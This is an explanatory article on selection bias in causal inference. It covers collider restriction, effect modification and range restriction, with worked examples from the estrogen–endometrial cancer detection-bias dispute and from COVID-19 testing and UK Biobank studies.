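# How Restricted Samples Distort Causal Conclusions, and Why Results from a Narrow Test Population May Not Transfer

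## Samples, target populations and three ways a restriction misleads

Selection bias is an error caused by how a study's cases are selected. A hospital can count only the patients who reach it, a university can follow only the applicants it admitted, and many psychologists study whichever students volunteer, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about people in general. Epidemiologists developed much of the theory. Economists and psychologists found the same problem in their own data, and it has more recently appeared in the testing of AI systems.

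The target population is all the people or situations the researcher wants a conclusion to cover. The study sample is the set of cases the researcher actually analyses, and the two can differ widely. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) works through a study of breastfeeding and asthma in Melbourne, where the target population is all babies born in the city who could be breastfed. The study recruited 5,279 infants at around age one, and only from families whose parents or guardians consented and could read and understand English. A substantial number of families dropped out before the children turned six, when the researchers recorded asthma.

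Two things are associated if knowing one changes what to expect of the other, even if neither causes the other. A causal effect is the difference in outcome between acting and not acting on the same cases. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, explains that a person either receives a vaccine or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes and measure the effect on that person. But if a coin toss decides who gets the vaccine, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference in their average outcomes estimates the average effect in the population the participants came from. That population may not be the one researchers want to learn about.

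*Toward a clearer definition of selection bias when estimating causal effects* (Lu, Cole and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of validity. A study has internal validity when its estimate equals the true causal effect in the study sample, and external validity when the true effect in the study sample equals the true effect in the target population.

### Reading a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from variable A to variable B means that A influences B. A path is any route between two variables that follows the arrows, whichever way they point. A path is open if it carries an association from one end to the other, and closed otherwise.

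In the diagram exercise → fitness → long life, the path is open, and the association it carries is a causal effect. The path in coffee ← smoking → lung cancer is also open, but coffee doesn't cause lung cancer in this diagram. Smokers drink more coffee and get more lung cancer, so coffee drinkers as a group get more lung cancer. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the two things under study, and comparing only people with the same smoking habits closes the path. In diabetes → hospital admission ← gallbladder disease, admission is a collider, a variable influenced by two or more others. This path is closed, but studying only admitted patients opens it. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, results can be biased if the analyst ignores a confounder or holds a collider fixed.

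This kind of diagram records assumptions. Rohde and Hazlett (2023) point out in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity* that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means assuming that no influence exists.

### Collider restriction

Take 100 invented people and two unrelated traits, each of which half the people have.

| | Have the second trait | Lack the second trait |
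|---|---|---|
| Have the first trait | 25 | 25 |
| Lack the first trait | 25 | 25 |

Half of the people with the first trait have the second, and so do half of the people without the first. A researcher who sees only people with at least one trait misses the 25 people in the bottom right cell, who have neither. Everyone left who lacks the first trait must have the second, while half of the 50 people with the first trait still have the second. The researcher therefore finds the second trait in 100% of people without the first and 50% of people with it, and collecting more people in the same way will only make this difference look more certain.

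The same restriction can reverse a real association. Suppose the invented figures are instead 40 people with both traits, 10 with only the first, 10 with only the second and 40 with neither. In the whole group, the second trait occurs in 80% of people with the first and 20% of people without it. If the 40 people with neither trait are excluded, it occurs in 80% of people with the first and 100% of people without it.

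The argument goes back to Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Berkson observed that a laboratory experimenter forms groups and then treats one of them, while a hospital statistician sorts patients into groups after the events being studied have happened. The resulting tables nevertheless look alike. His example was diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. A hospital patient without diabetes must have come in for some other reason, and cholecystitis is one such reason.

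A selection rule can mislead without being as strict as "at least one trait". In an invented example, a town of 10,000 has 1,000 people with diabetes and 1,000 with cholecystitis. The two diseases are unrelated, so 100 people have both. The hospital admits 75% of people with both diseases, 50% of people with exactly one, and 10% of everybody else. Its wards then hold 75 people with both diseases, 450 with diabetes only, 450 with cholecystitis only and 810 with neither. Cholecystitis occurs in 14% of the diabetic patients and 36% of the other patients, although in the town it occurs in 10% of people with diabetes and 10% of people without it.

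To calculate the size of this distortion, we multiply the admission rate for people with both diseases by the rate for people with neither, then divide by the product of the two rates for people with only one disease. Here the resulting factor is (0.75 × 0.10) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.3. The odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 when two things are unrelated, therefore falls from 1 in the town to 0.3 in the hospital. If the hospital had admitted a third of the people with neither disease, the factor would have been exactly 1 and there would have been no false association. Rohde and Hazlett acknowledge such exceptions. They regard many of them as depending on an exact balance that a researcher could not easily defend, though some are plausible.

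In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a Professor Henschen's claim, based on autopsies, that people with arteriosclerosis (hardened arteries) tended not to have cancer. At the end of the 1950s, the statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, used a small numerical example to show that different risks of dying from the two diseases could produce this pattern among the dead, even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

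*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) gives the general form of selection bias in studies of causes. The researcher restricts to, or statistically adjusts for, a common effect of two variables, where one is the treatment or a cause of the treatment and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. In *Selection Bias Requires Selection*, Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich (2024) reserve the term "collider restriction bias" for cases where the researcher leaves people out.

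Randomization does not prevent bias from a restriction applied afterward. *Chapter 8* of a set of University of California, Davis, course notes on causal inference gives the example of folic acid and heart malformations. Folic acid makes miscarriage less likely and a malformed heart makes it more likely, so live birth is a collider. Even in a perfectly randomized trial, comparing only live births would produce a spurious association between folic acid and malformations. For example, folic acid could allow some fetuses with malformed hearts to survive to birth when they would otherwise have miscarried, making malformations look more common among the treated.

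### Restriction to one level of an effect modifier

An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size or sign of a causal effect depends. For example, a hypothetical drug might cut the yearly risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10% in older patients and from 4% to 2% in younger ones. A flawless trial in older patients would show that the drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 people each year. In a target population that is half old and half young, it would prevent 6. The trial's result is correct for its participants, but the average effect depends on the mix of people, which is different in the target population.

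How much this matters depends on how strongly the effect is modified and how much the mix differs. *Writing a discussion section* notes that when an effect grows with age, a sample with a mean age of 54 will hardly mislead about a population with a mean age of 52. How the researcher expresses the result also matters, as Wijesuriya and colleagues point out in general terms. The invented drug halves the risk in both age groups, so the statement "it halves the risk" carries over from the trial to the target population, but the statement "it prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 people" does not.

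### Range restriction

In the third failure, the relationship is real and may be the same everywhere, but the sample contains too little variation to show it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each weekly hour of practice adds one word per minute to a person's typing speed, and that other causes make speeds vary with a standard deviation of 5 words per minute. Among people whose practice is evenly spread between 0 and 20 hours, the correlation between practice and speed is about 0.76. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) Among people who all practise between 9 and 11 hours, it is about 0.11. An extra hour still adds one word per minute in this group, but differences in practice can change speed by at most 2 words per minute, which is small compared with the variation from other causes.

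A reader who takes a correlation of 0.11 to mean that practice hardly matters has confused the strength of a correlation with the size of an effect. If the spread of practice hours in the target population is known, a standard formula can often correct the correlation for the narrow sample. The estimated gain per hour is undistorted here only because the sample was restricted on practice hours, the cause. If a typing school had kept only people within a narrow band of speeds, it would have restricted the outcome instead. The estimated gain per hour would then shrink as well, and the study would lose its internal validity.

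### Two types of selection bias

Lu and colleagues proposed to bring the competing definitions of selection bias under one heading and then to divide it in two. Their division amounts to a sum:

estimate − effect in the target = (estimate − effect in the sample) + (effect in the sample − effect in the target)

The first bracket is type 1 selection bias, a failure of internal validity that usually comes from restricting the sample to one level of a collider. The second bracket is type 2 selection bias, a failure of external validity that comes from restricting the sample to one level of an effect modifier. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had already named the left-hand side target bias and shown that a study with perfect internal validity can still have a large target bias. Range restriction in its pure form falls outside this scheme because it weakens a correlation without biasing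 the estimated effect.

One study can have both types of problem. If breastfeeding and asthma each influenced which Melbourne families stayed until the child was six, the comparison among those who stayed has a type 1 problem. If breastfeeding affects asthma differently in families that do not speak English, the study also has a type 2 problem.

The difference matters in practice when a researcher limits a claim to the people studied. This solves the problem for the heart drug, because the second bracket is zero once the target is redefined as older patients. With the two traits, the limited claim is true only as a description: among those 75 people, the first trait goes with less of the second. The causal claim is false even for them, because giving one of them the first trait would not take away the second. Rohde and Hazlett quote Richard Berk's 1983 warning that limiting the claim this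 way offers "no escape".

In studies of police use of force, for example, administrative records cover only encounters in which an officer stopped someone. The civilian's race, as the officer perceives it, may influence whether a stop happens. So may circumstances that the records omit, some of which also make force more likely. The stop is then a collider. If officers stop minority civilians on slight grounds and white civilians only on serious ones, the recorded stops of white civilians will be more dangerous on average, and comparing how often officers used force against each group will understate the effect of race. The estimate will be wrong even for the recorded stops, as well as for encounters in general.

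Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, show that the rule in Lu and colleagues' two-part scheme for spotting type 1 bias in a diagram can miss cases. One is treatment → outcome → selection, where selection is not a collider. In an extreme version, only people who fell ill enter the study, so the illness rate is 100% with and without treatment, and the study hides any effect of treatment.

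They also found an ambiguity in the phrase "the effect in the sample". Suppose a company offers flexible hours to reduce sick days and studies its current employees. If the programme leads people with chronic illnesses to stay, "current employees" will refer to different groups with and without the programme. The company may want to know the net difference in sick days, but because that figure compares two different groups, it is generally not a causal effect on anyone. The definition of selection bias is also unsettled. Some epidemiologists do not count effect modification alone as selection bias, and *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature* (Lu, Howe and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept that is still changing.

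### When a restricted sample does no harm

An unrepresentative sample can still be a good one. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites the classic study of smoking and lung cancer among British doctors. Doctors are not typical of the population, yet the study helped to confirm one of the best-established causal relationships in medicine. If an effect is the same for everyone, the second bracket in the sum is zero whoever takes part. Similarly, Bulbulia argues that if a vaccine's effect does not vary between populations, testing it in one may be as good as testing it in all of them, and cheaper.

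Restriction can also prevent confounding, and *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* (Boccia, La Torre and colleagues, 2007) lists it among the ways to do so. To find out whether coffee causes lung cancer, a researcher can study only people who have never smoked, so that smoking can't confound the result. The result then applies to people who have never smoked, and coffee might conceivably affect a smoker's lungs differently. This is a type 2 risk, but it is often worth accepting to remove a confounder.

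Whether selection comes before or after treatment assignment also matters. If people enter a study before a coin toss assigns their treatment, selection cannot differ systematically between the two groups. If few participants then drop out, the estimate is unbiased for them, even if they are unrepresentative. The remaining concern is effect modification.

The bias from collider restriction varies widely in size. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* reports simulations of studies that use inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment. Selection badly biased the estimates when the risk factor strongly influenced who entered the study, but moderate selection caused limited bias across a range of realistic settings. Reweighting, which counts under-represented people more heavily, reduced the bias only when the researcher could accurately model people's chances of entering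 the study. When selection was moderate and the model was wrong, reweighting could distort the estimates more than the selection had.

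## Estrogen and endometrial cancer: studying only women who were examined

In the early 1970s, many American doctors prescribed estrogen to women during and after menopause, mainly to relieve hot flushes. Starting in 1975, a series of case-control studies linked the treatment to cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the uterus. In these studies, researchers compared how many women with the cancer (the cases) and how many comparable women without it (the controls) had taken estrogen. The odds ratio is the odds of estrogen use among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. If the disease is rare and the study is unbiased, this ratio is close to the factor by which estrogen multiplies the risk.

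A chapter in GLOWM, an online library of women's medicine, lists nine studies of long-term estrogen users. Their risk ratios for endometrial cancer range from about 2 to 11, with most between 3 and 8. The chapter also reports that 3.6% of estrogen users develop the cancer in the ten years from age 50, compared with 0.8% of nonusers.

### The objection and the alternative design

In *Alternative analytic methods for case-control studies of estrogens and endometrial cancer* (1978), Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein, two physicians at Yale, suggested that much of this excess might come from the way doctors find the cancer. Estrogen can make a woman bleed from the uterus even if she has no cancer. When she sees a doctor about the bleeding, the doctor examines the endometrium and sometimes finds a cancer that was causing no symptoms. A woman with the same silent cancer who doesn't take estrogen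 doesn't bleed, so she isn't examined and her cancer isn't found. Cancer would then be diagnosed more often in estrogen users even if it were no more common among them. This is detection bias, which arises when one group is examined more closely than another, so that more of its cases are found.

*Measurement bias* (2020) draws the objection as a causal diagram: estrogen → bleeding → noticed bleeding → diagnosed cancer. This open path connects estrogen to the diagnosis without passing through the disease. The paper separates bleeding from noticed bleeding because only bleeding that the woman or her doctor knows about can lead to an examination.

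Horwitz and Feinstein addressed this problem by comparing women who had all been examined. They ran two case-control studies. In one, they chose subjects in the conventional way. In the other, all the cases and controls had undergone either a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) or a dilatation and curettage (D&C), in which a doctor widens the cervix and scrapes tissue from the lining of the uterus. Both procedures let a doctor inspect that lining, the endometrium. Since every woman in the second study had been examined, extra examination of estrogen users could no longer produce extra cases.

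The conventional study found an odds ratio of 11.98. For the alternative study, *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) reports 2.30, but the abstract of the 1978 paper reports 1.7. With either figure, most of the apparent risk disappears.

### How the remedy can hide a real effect

George Hutchison and Kenneth Rothman, epidemiologists at Harvard, replied in an editorial, *Correcting a bias?* (1978), and Greenland and Neutra addressed the same problem in *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections* (1981). Endometrial cancer, like estrogen, causes bleeding, so bleeding is a collider in the diagram (estrogen → bleeding ← cancer). Bleeding also leads to examination (bleeding → examination), so choosing only women who were examined is roughly the same as choosing women who bled. As with Berkson's hospital patients, a woman who bleeds without taking estrogen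 must have some other reason for bleeding, such as cancer.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 2% of women on estrogen and 0.5% of women off it have cancer, and that estrogen causes the difference. Of the women with cancer, 90% bleed, whether or not they take estrogen. Of the women without cancer, 30% bleed if they take estrogen and 5% if they don't. With 20,000 women in each group, the numbers are as follows.

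| | On estrogen | Off estrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 400 | 100 |
| No cancer | 19,600 | 19,900 |
| Cancer, and bleeds | 360 | 90 |
| No cancer, but bleeds | 5,880 | 995 |

Among all the women, the odds ratio is (400 × 19,900) ÷ (100 × 19,600), or about 4.1. Among the women who bled, it is (360 × 995) ÷ (90 × 5,880), or about 0.68. The drug multiplies the risk of cancer by four, but a researcher who studied only those women would conclude that it protects against cancer.

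The bleeding rates alone determine the size of the error. By the rule used earlier for Berkson's hospital, the factor is (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90), which simplifies to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth. The more often estrogen makes healthy women bleed, the safer it looks among women who bled. If the true odds ratio were 11.98, the odds ratio among women who bled would be 2.0, which lies between the two figures reported for Horwitz and Feinstein's alternative study. The rates are invented, so this match is not evidence about the real rates, but the calculation shows that we would expect a large drop even if the conventional estimate were right.

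Restricting the study to women who bled also makes cancer look far more common. In the example, among women not taking estrogen, 8.3% of those who bleed have cancer, compared with 0.5% overall. *Histological signatures of hormone replacement therapy in the endometrium*, a recent review, still lists this inflated rate as a weakness of research on hormone treatment, because many studies follow women who came to a single clinic with bleeding.

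Hulka, Grimson and colleagues (1980) tested the disputed controls on real patients in *"Alternative" controls in a case-control study of endometrial cancer and exogenous estrogen*. They compared 256 women with endometrial cancer at a North Carolina hospital with three control groups: 316 women admitted for a D&C, 224 other gynecology patients and 321 women from the community. The D&C controls had used estrogen more often than the other two control groups, as one would expect if estrogen had caused some of the bleeding that brought them in. They had also used it more often than the women with cancer, so a comparison with them, without further adjustment, would have made estrogen look protective, as in the invented example.

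Smith and VanderWeele later calculated how strong the selection would have to be to account for the gap between 11.98 and 2.30, a ratio of 5.2. They assumed that cancer is more common in women who had a diagnostic procedure, among both users and nonusers. Under that assumption, selection can explain the whole gap only if cancer is more than 5.2 times as common among nonusers who had a procedure as among nonusers who did not. This condition is easy to meet, since doctors perform these procedures largely when they suspect disease. In the invented example, if we treat bleeding as equivalent to being examined, cancer is more than 150 times as common in the examined nonusers. However, the calculation gives the most bias that selection of a given strength could cause. The actual bias could be smaller, so the calculation does not establish that selection produced the gap.

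### When the remedy works

Horwitz and Feinstein's reasoning was sound under different assumptions about the disease. Suppose, again with invented figures, that estrogen has no effect on cancer, so 0.5% of women in both groups have it, and that the cancers cause no symptoms. Doctors find 40% of the cancers in women on estrogen, because the drug makes many of these women bleed, and 10% of the cancers in women off it.

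| | On estrogen | Off estrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 100 | 100 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 40 | 10 |
| No cancer diagnosed | 19,960 | 19,990 |

A conventional study has data only from the last two rows. Its odds ratio is (40 × 19,990) ÷ (10 × 19,960), or about 4.0, even though the drug is harmless.

The alternative design gives the right answer here. If the cancers cause no bleeding, a woman's chance of being examined depends on whether she takes estrogen but not on whether she has cancer, so examination is no longer a collider. Doctors examine 8,000 of the women on estrogen and find 40 cancers, and examine 2,000 of the women off it and find 10. The cancer rate is 0.5% in both groups, so the odds ratio is 1.

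In the first example, by contrast, the conventional study gets the right answer. If doctors examine every woman who bleeds and find every cancer among them, they diagnose 360 cancers in women taking estrogen and 90 in women not taking it. They miss a tenth of the cancers in each group, so the odds ratio is again about 4.1.

A conventional odds ratio of about 4 is therefore consistent with a drug that quadruples the risk and with a drug that has no effect on it, and collecting more patients would not distinguish between them. Robins (2001) used causal diagrams to make this point in *Data, design and background knowledge in etiologic inference*. The original controversy was partly about whether to stratify on vaginal bleeding, that is, to compare only women with the same bleeding history. Robins showed that the answer depends on what one assumes about the biology.

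### How many cancers stay silent

The biological assumption that matters most is the share of endometrial cancers that would never come to light without estrogen. For a rare disease, a conventional study's odds ratio is roughly the true one multiplied by

(share of users' cancers that doctors find) ÷ (share of nonusers' cancers that doctors find).

In the first example this factor is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, and in the second it is 40 ÷ 10, or 4. Doctors can't find more than 100% of the cancers in estrogen users, so the factor can be large only if they find a small share of the cancers in nonusers. To turn a true odds ratio of 2.30 into 11.98, the factor must be at least 5.2, which means doctors find no more than about 19% of nonusers' cancers. If the true ratio is 1.7, the limit is about 14%. Horwitz and Feinstein's correction therefore works only if at least four out of every five cancers in women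 who don't take estrogen go undiagnosed.

Doctors often cite the figure that about 90% of women with endometrial cancer have had abnormal bleeding, but this doesn't show that silent disease is rare. The figure comes from women with a diagnosis, and bleeding is what usually leads to one, so it is affected by the same selection that is in dispute. Even if most endometrial cancers were silent, most women diagnosed with the disease could still have had bleeding.

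Autopsies and operations for other conditions are more informative, because a pathologist can find a cancer that neither the woman nor her doctor suspected. Horwitz, Feinstein and colleagues (1981) used autopsies to support their case in *Necropsy diagnosis of endometrial cancer and detection-bias in case/control studies*. Silent cancers certainly exist, but the problem for the detection-bias account is that it requires so many of them. *On the age-dependent association*, a nationwide study of women with breast cancer, found that only a low proportion of endometrial cancers had been diagnosed at autopsy, both in those women and in the general population. This is weak evidence on its own, since many women who die never have an autopsy.

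A better estimate comes from uteri that surgeons removed for conditions they believed to be benign. *Incidence, Prognosis, and Management of Occult Endometrial Carcinoma After Hysterectomy*, a recent meta-analysis, reports unsuspected endometrial cancer in 0.33% of these cases. Results varied between studies, and the plausible range for a given setting is from below 0.1% to about 0.9%. Rates were several times higher in women of 55 and over than in younger women.

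Detection bias would require much more undiagnosed cancer than this. According to the GLOWM chapter, doctors diagnose the cancer in 0.8% of nonusers between the ages of 50 and 60. If that were only 19% of the true total, another 3.4% of these women would have had an undiagnosed cancer, about ten times the pooled figure from hysterectomies and nearly four times the top of the range. The comparison is rough. Women who have a hysterectomy are not typical, some were examined beforehand, which had already removed known cancers from the count, and most of the operations took place long after the 1970s. But each of these differences would have to introduce a large error to close the gap.

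A cancer can also cause no bleeding at first but bleed later. ecancer's *Ultrasonography capable of detecting endometrial cancer before symptoms are evident* reports on a British screening study in which 96 women with cancer had no postmenopausal bleeding at the time of their scan. If such a cancer would have bled a year later anyway, an early examination makes the diagnosis earlier but doesn't add a case in the long run. Something similar happened in the breast cancer study, where 38% of the endometrial cancers from the first year of follow-up were diagnosed in the same month as the breast cancer. The researchers suspected that the breast cancer had only hastened the diagnosis of endometrial cancers that were already causing symptoms. Excluding these cases did not change the general pattern of the results.

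### Advanced cancers and scheduled examinations

Another way to test for detection bias is to look at cancers that are hard to miss. If estrogen only led doctors to find small, harmless tumors, the excess should be confined to early disease, and users might even have fewer advanced cancers because doctors would have caught some of them sooner. In *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer* (1985), Shapiro and colleagues compared 425 women with the cancer to 792 controls. Women who had used estrogen for at least a year had 5.2 times the risk of stage I or II cancer that nonusers had. For stages III and IV, where the cancer has spread further, they had 3.1 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4).

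Extra examination alone does not easily explain the excess of advanced cancers. The ratio could be lower for advanced disease because detection bias somewhat inflates the figure for early disease, or because estrogen tends to cause less aggressive tumors. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap.

The test depends on silent cancers being mostly early ones, and newer evidence on this is mixed. *Incidence and Outcomes of Occult Uterine Cancer in Uteri Removed for Prolapse* compared cancers that surgeons found by accident with cancers diagnosed before surgery. The unsuspected cancers were smaller and more often the lowest grade (85.2% versus 52.1%), which suggests slower growth. But the share at stage I or II was about the same (87.5% versus 83.7%). Only about 30 women had an unsuspected cancer, so the study could easily have missed a difference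 in stage.

Other evidence from the period did little to settle the dispute. In February 1979 The Harvard Crimson's *Published study proves link between estrogen* reported on a new study. Rothman called the risks "remarkably high", and the study found that the risk fell quickly once women stopped taking estrogen. Both sides could have predicted this fall, because a woman who stops the drug also stops bleeding from it, which gives her doctor less reason to examine her.

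Critics of the case-control studies also argued that a doctor may prescribe estrogen to treat bleeding that an undiagnosed cancer has already caused, in which case the cancer leads to the estrogen use. *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies* reports that about 10% of the estrogen users in one study, and 7 of 23 in another, said they had been given the drug for uterine bleeding. Removing a tenth of the estrogen users from the cases would lower an odds ratio of 4 to 3.6, and removing 7 in 23 would lower it to about 2.8. Both calculations keep all the controls, so they overstate the correction if some controls also took estrogen for bleeding. Such prescriptions could explain part of a fourfold excess, but not most of it.

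A randomized trial with examinations at fixed times avoids all these problems. Researchers assign estrogen at random, so early bleeding can't influence who takes it. They examine every woman whether or not she bleeds, which equalizes monitoring without selecting women based on a consequence of the disease. Horwitz and Feinstein also wanted equal monitoring, but they got it by studying only women whom doctors had already decided to examine.

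The American PEPI trial (Postmenopausal Estrogen/Progestin Interventions), which reported its endometrial results in 1996, came close to this design. Its researchers sampled the endometrium yearly in women with a uterus. Over three years, about 34% of those taking estrogen alone developed complex or atypical hyperplasia, forms of overgrowth that can precede cancer, compared with about 1% of those taking a placebo. The trial was too small and too short to compare cancer rates, and hyperplasia often does not become cancer. But because both groups were monitored equally, the trial established that estrogen alone causes changes that can develop into cancer.

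By then most researchers had already accepted that estrogen causes endometrial cancer. *The cancer question* (1989), a review, reported a tenfold increase in risk after long-term use of high doses of unopposed estrogen, meaning estrogen taken without a progestogen, a hormone that protects the endometrium. In *Unopposed estrogen and endometrial cancer*, LaCroix, Simunic and Vukicevic (2019) described the causal link as "unquestionable". The size of the increase is less certain. It depends on dose and length of use, and some detection bias probably remains in the older case-control estimates, although far too little to account for them.

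## COVID-19 and UK Biobank: studying only people who were tested or volunteered

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers studying who caught the disease and who became seriously ill used the records they could get, which covered people who had taken a test, hospital patients and volunteers who reported their health through a phone app. Very few surveys tested people at random. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that all three kinds of record could create false risk factors and hide real ones. The disease affects who takes a test, who goes to hospital and who uses the app. If a suspected risk factor also affects these, entry to the study is a collider.

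### Why smoking could look protective

Selection alone could make smokers appear underrepresented among COVID-19 patients. Early in 2020, Miyara and colleagues reported that few patients with symptomatic COVID-19 were daily smokers, and some readers wondered whether tobacco protected against the virus.

Suppose that in an imaginary town of 100,000 people, 20,000 smoke, and the virus has infected 2% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Half of the infected people in each group get tested. People without the virus get tested only if they have a cough or a similar symptom. Smokers cough more, so 10% of uninfected smokers get tested, compared with 4% of uninfected non-smokers.

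| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 400 | 1,600 |
| Not infected | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| Infected and tested | 200 | 800 |
| Not infected, but tested | 1,960 | 3,136 |

Among the people tested, 9% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the virus. The odds ratio is (200 × 3,136) ÷ (800 × 1,960), or 0.40, although smoking has no effect on infection in this town.

In many countries, frontline health workers could get a test far more easily than other people. If health workers smoke more or less than the public, smoking is associated with being tested through occupation, even if it doesn't cause testing. Griffith and colleagues point out that this association is enough to allow collider bias in a study of tested people.

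Occupation can distort other comparisons. In a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020, only health workers and people ill enough to need a hospital got tests. Many health workers who tested positive would then have mild cases, while everyone else who tested positive would be severely ill. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that health workers get milder disease, even if their heavy exposure to the virus makes it worse.

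Hospital data have the problem Berkson described. Smokers, obese people and people with chronic conditions are often in hospital for reasons unrelated to the virus, which makes these risk factors look less dangerous than they are.

Estimates from volunteers using a British symptom-tracking app were even less stable. Users taking ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms suggesting COVID-19, even after researchers adjusted for age, weight and several diseases. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio had been above four. Among users who had been tested, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. An effect of the drug on infection should not vary this much between subsets, and Griffith and colleagues considered differences in selection the simplest explanation. People who take heart medicine may worry more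 about the virus and be more willing to sign up, and people with symptoms may be more likely to keep reporting. But people with very severe symptoms may be too ill to report anything, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

To see how selective testing had been, the researchers used UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Of 486,967 participants, 1,410 had a COVID-19 test on record. The researchers checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, at a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the characteristics flagged. If testing had been random, almost none should have been flagged. The list included frailty, medication, air pollution, diet, blood pressure, social position and psychological traits. One of the strongest associations was with genetic ancestry, which makes it risky to compare ethnic groups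 using only the people tested.

If a characteristic is associated with being tested, it probably affects testing, which is one of the two causal links needed for collider bias. The other link, from infection to testing, is hard to doubt. But this doesn't show that the characteristic's association with COVID-19 is false.

### How strong the selection would have to be

Researchers who know nothing about the people who were never tested can't measure the selection, but they can still work out how much of it would explain the result, as in the estrogen dispute. Griffith and colleagues write each person's chance of entering the sample as a baseline, plus an amount for having the risk factor, an amount for having the disease and a further amount for having both. This gives four entry rates, and the rule used earlier for Berkson's hospital converts them into the odds ratio that would appear if the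 risk factor had no effect.

In the invented town, someone who saw only the odds ratio of 0.40 could calculate how much selection would be needed to produce it. If infected smokers and infected non-smokers are equally likely to get a test, selection explains the whole result only if uninfected smokers are tested 2.5 times as often as uninfected non-smokers. A doctor could judge whether smokers' coughs would plausibly lead to that much extra testing.

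For the reported smoking association, the researchers assumed that 27% of the population smoked, compared with 5% of the sample, and tried many combinations of values for the other quantities. With no true effect of smoking, 40% of the combinations produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5. That percentage depends on which combinations they chose to try, so it is not the probability that the smoking result was false. They also set smoking's effect on the chance of entering the sample equal to the 22-point gap in smoking rates, although these are different quantities. The exercise shows that ordinary-looking selection can produce an association as large as the reported one, but not that it did so in this case.

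Another check is to look for an association between infection and a characteristic that can't affect it. If the sample shows one, selection is a likely cause.

Later research did not establish that smoking protects against COVID-19. Studies of whole-population health records gave mixed results, partly depending on whether researchers adjusted for chronic lung disease, which smoking can cause. Genetic studies generally suggested that smoking makes severe COVID-19 more likely, but several of them relied on UK Biobank, whose sample had already been shaped by a different kind of selection before the pandemic.

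### Half a million volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank mailed invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 503,317 of them, or 5.45%, joined. The rate was 9% among people aged 60 and over and 3% among those in their early forties. It was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived.

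UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier than the public. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rates were 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below for women. However, the smokers aged 45 to 54 who joined were more likely than other smokers their age to smoke at least 20 cigarettes a day. Prostate cancer was also more common among participants than in the country as a whole, possibly because men who volunteer for health studies are also more likely to get checked.

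Researchers agree that data from these volunteers give wrong estimates of how common a behaviour such as smoking is in the population. It is harder to tell whether the data also give wrong estimates of how one thing is related to another.

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) simulated a population of 9 million people, each with a trait, an outcome and a genetic score (a count of variants that influence the trait). The score was unrelated to the outcome. The trait and the outcome each affected who took part, and about 500,000 people did. The researchers estimated the association between score and outcome among the participants, and repeated each scenario 100 times. Since the true association was zero, about 95 of the 100 confidence intervals should have included zero.

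With weak selection, where a step of one standard deviation in the trait or the outcome multiplied the odds of being missing by 1.2, between 89 and 97 intervals did. With strong selection, where the same step multiplied the odds by 1.8, 45 did when the score explained 1% of the variation in the trait, and none did when it explained 4%.

The false associations were tiny, however. The largest was 0.008 standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the score, and it was statistically significant only because the sample included half a million people. The errors mattered more in practice when the researchers gave the trait a real effect on the outcome. In one strong-selection scenario, the true coefficient was 0.020 and the average estimate was 0.013, about a third too small.

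They also found a possible real case of collider bias in a study of children born around Bristol and their mothers. In the full study, mothers with a higher genetic score for smoking were no more or less likely to have a degree (odds ratio 1.01). A smaller sub-study included only mothers and children who had given DNA samples on several occasions. Smokers were less likely to be in it and graduates were more likely, and among its members a higher smoking score was associated with having a degree (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). Collider bias would produce an association in this direction, since a smoker who stays in a study for years probably has something else that keeps her there, such as education. But the estimate comes from 791 women and its confidence interval nearly includes 1, so chance could also explain it.

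### The case against requiring representative samples

Kenneth Rothman, who had criticized the remedy in the estrogen dispute, also opposed the idea that the participants in a good study must resemble the population. *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) starts from the view that the purpose of science is to generalize. People did not need a random sample of the world's wood to learn that rubbing wood together can make fire, or that the wood's dryness matters and its size and shape do not.

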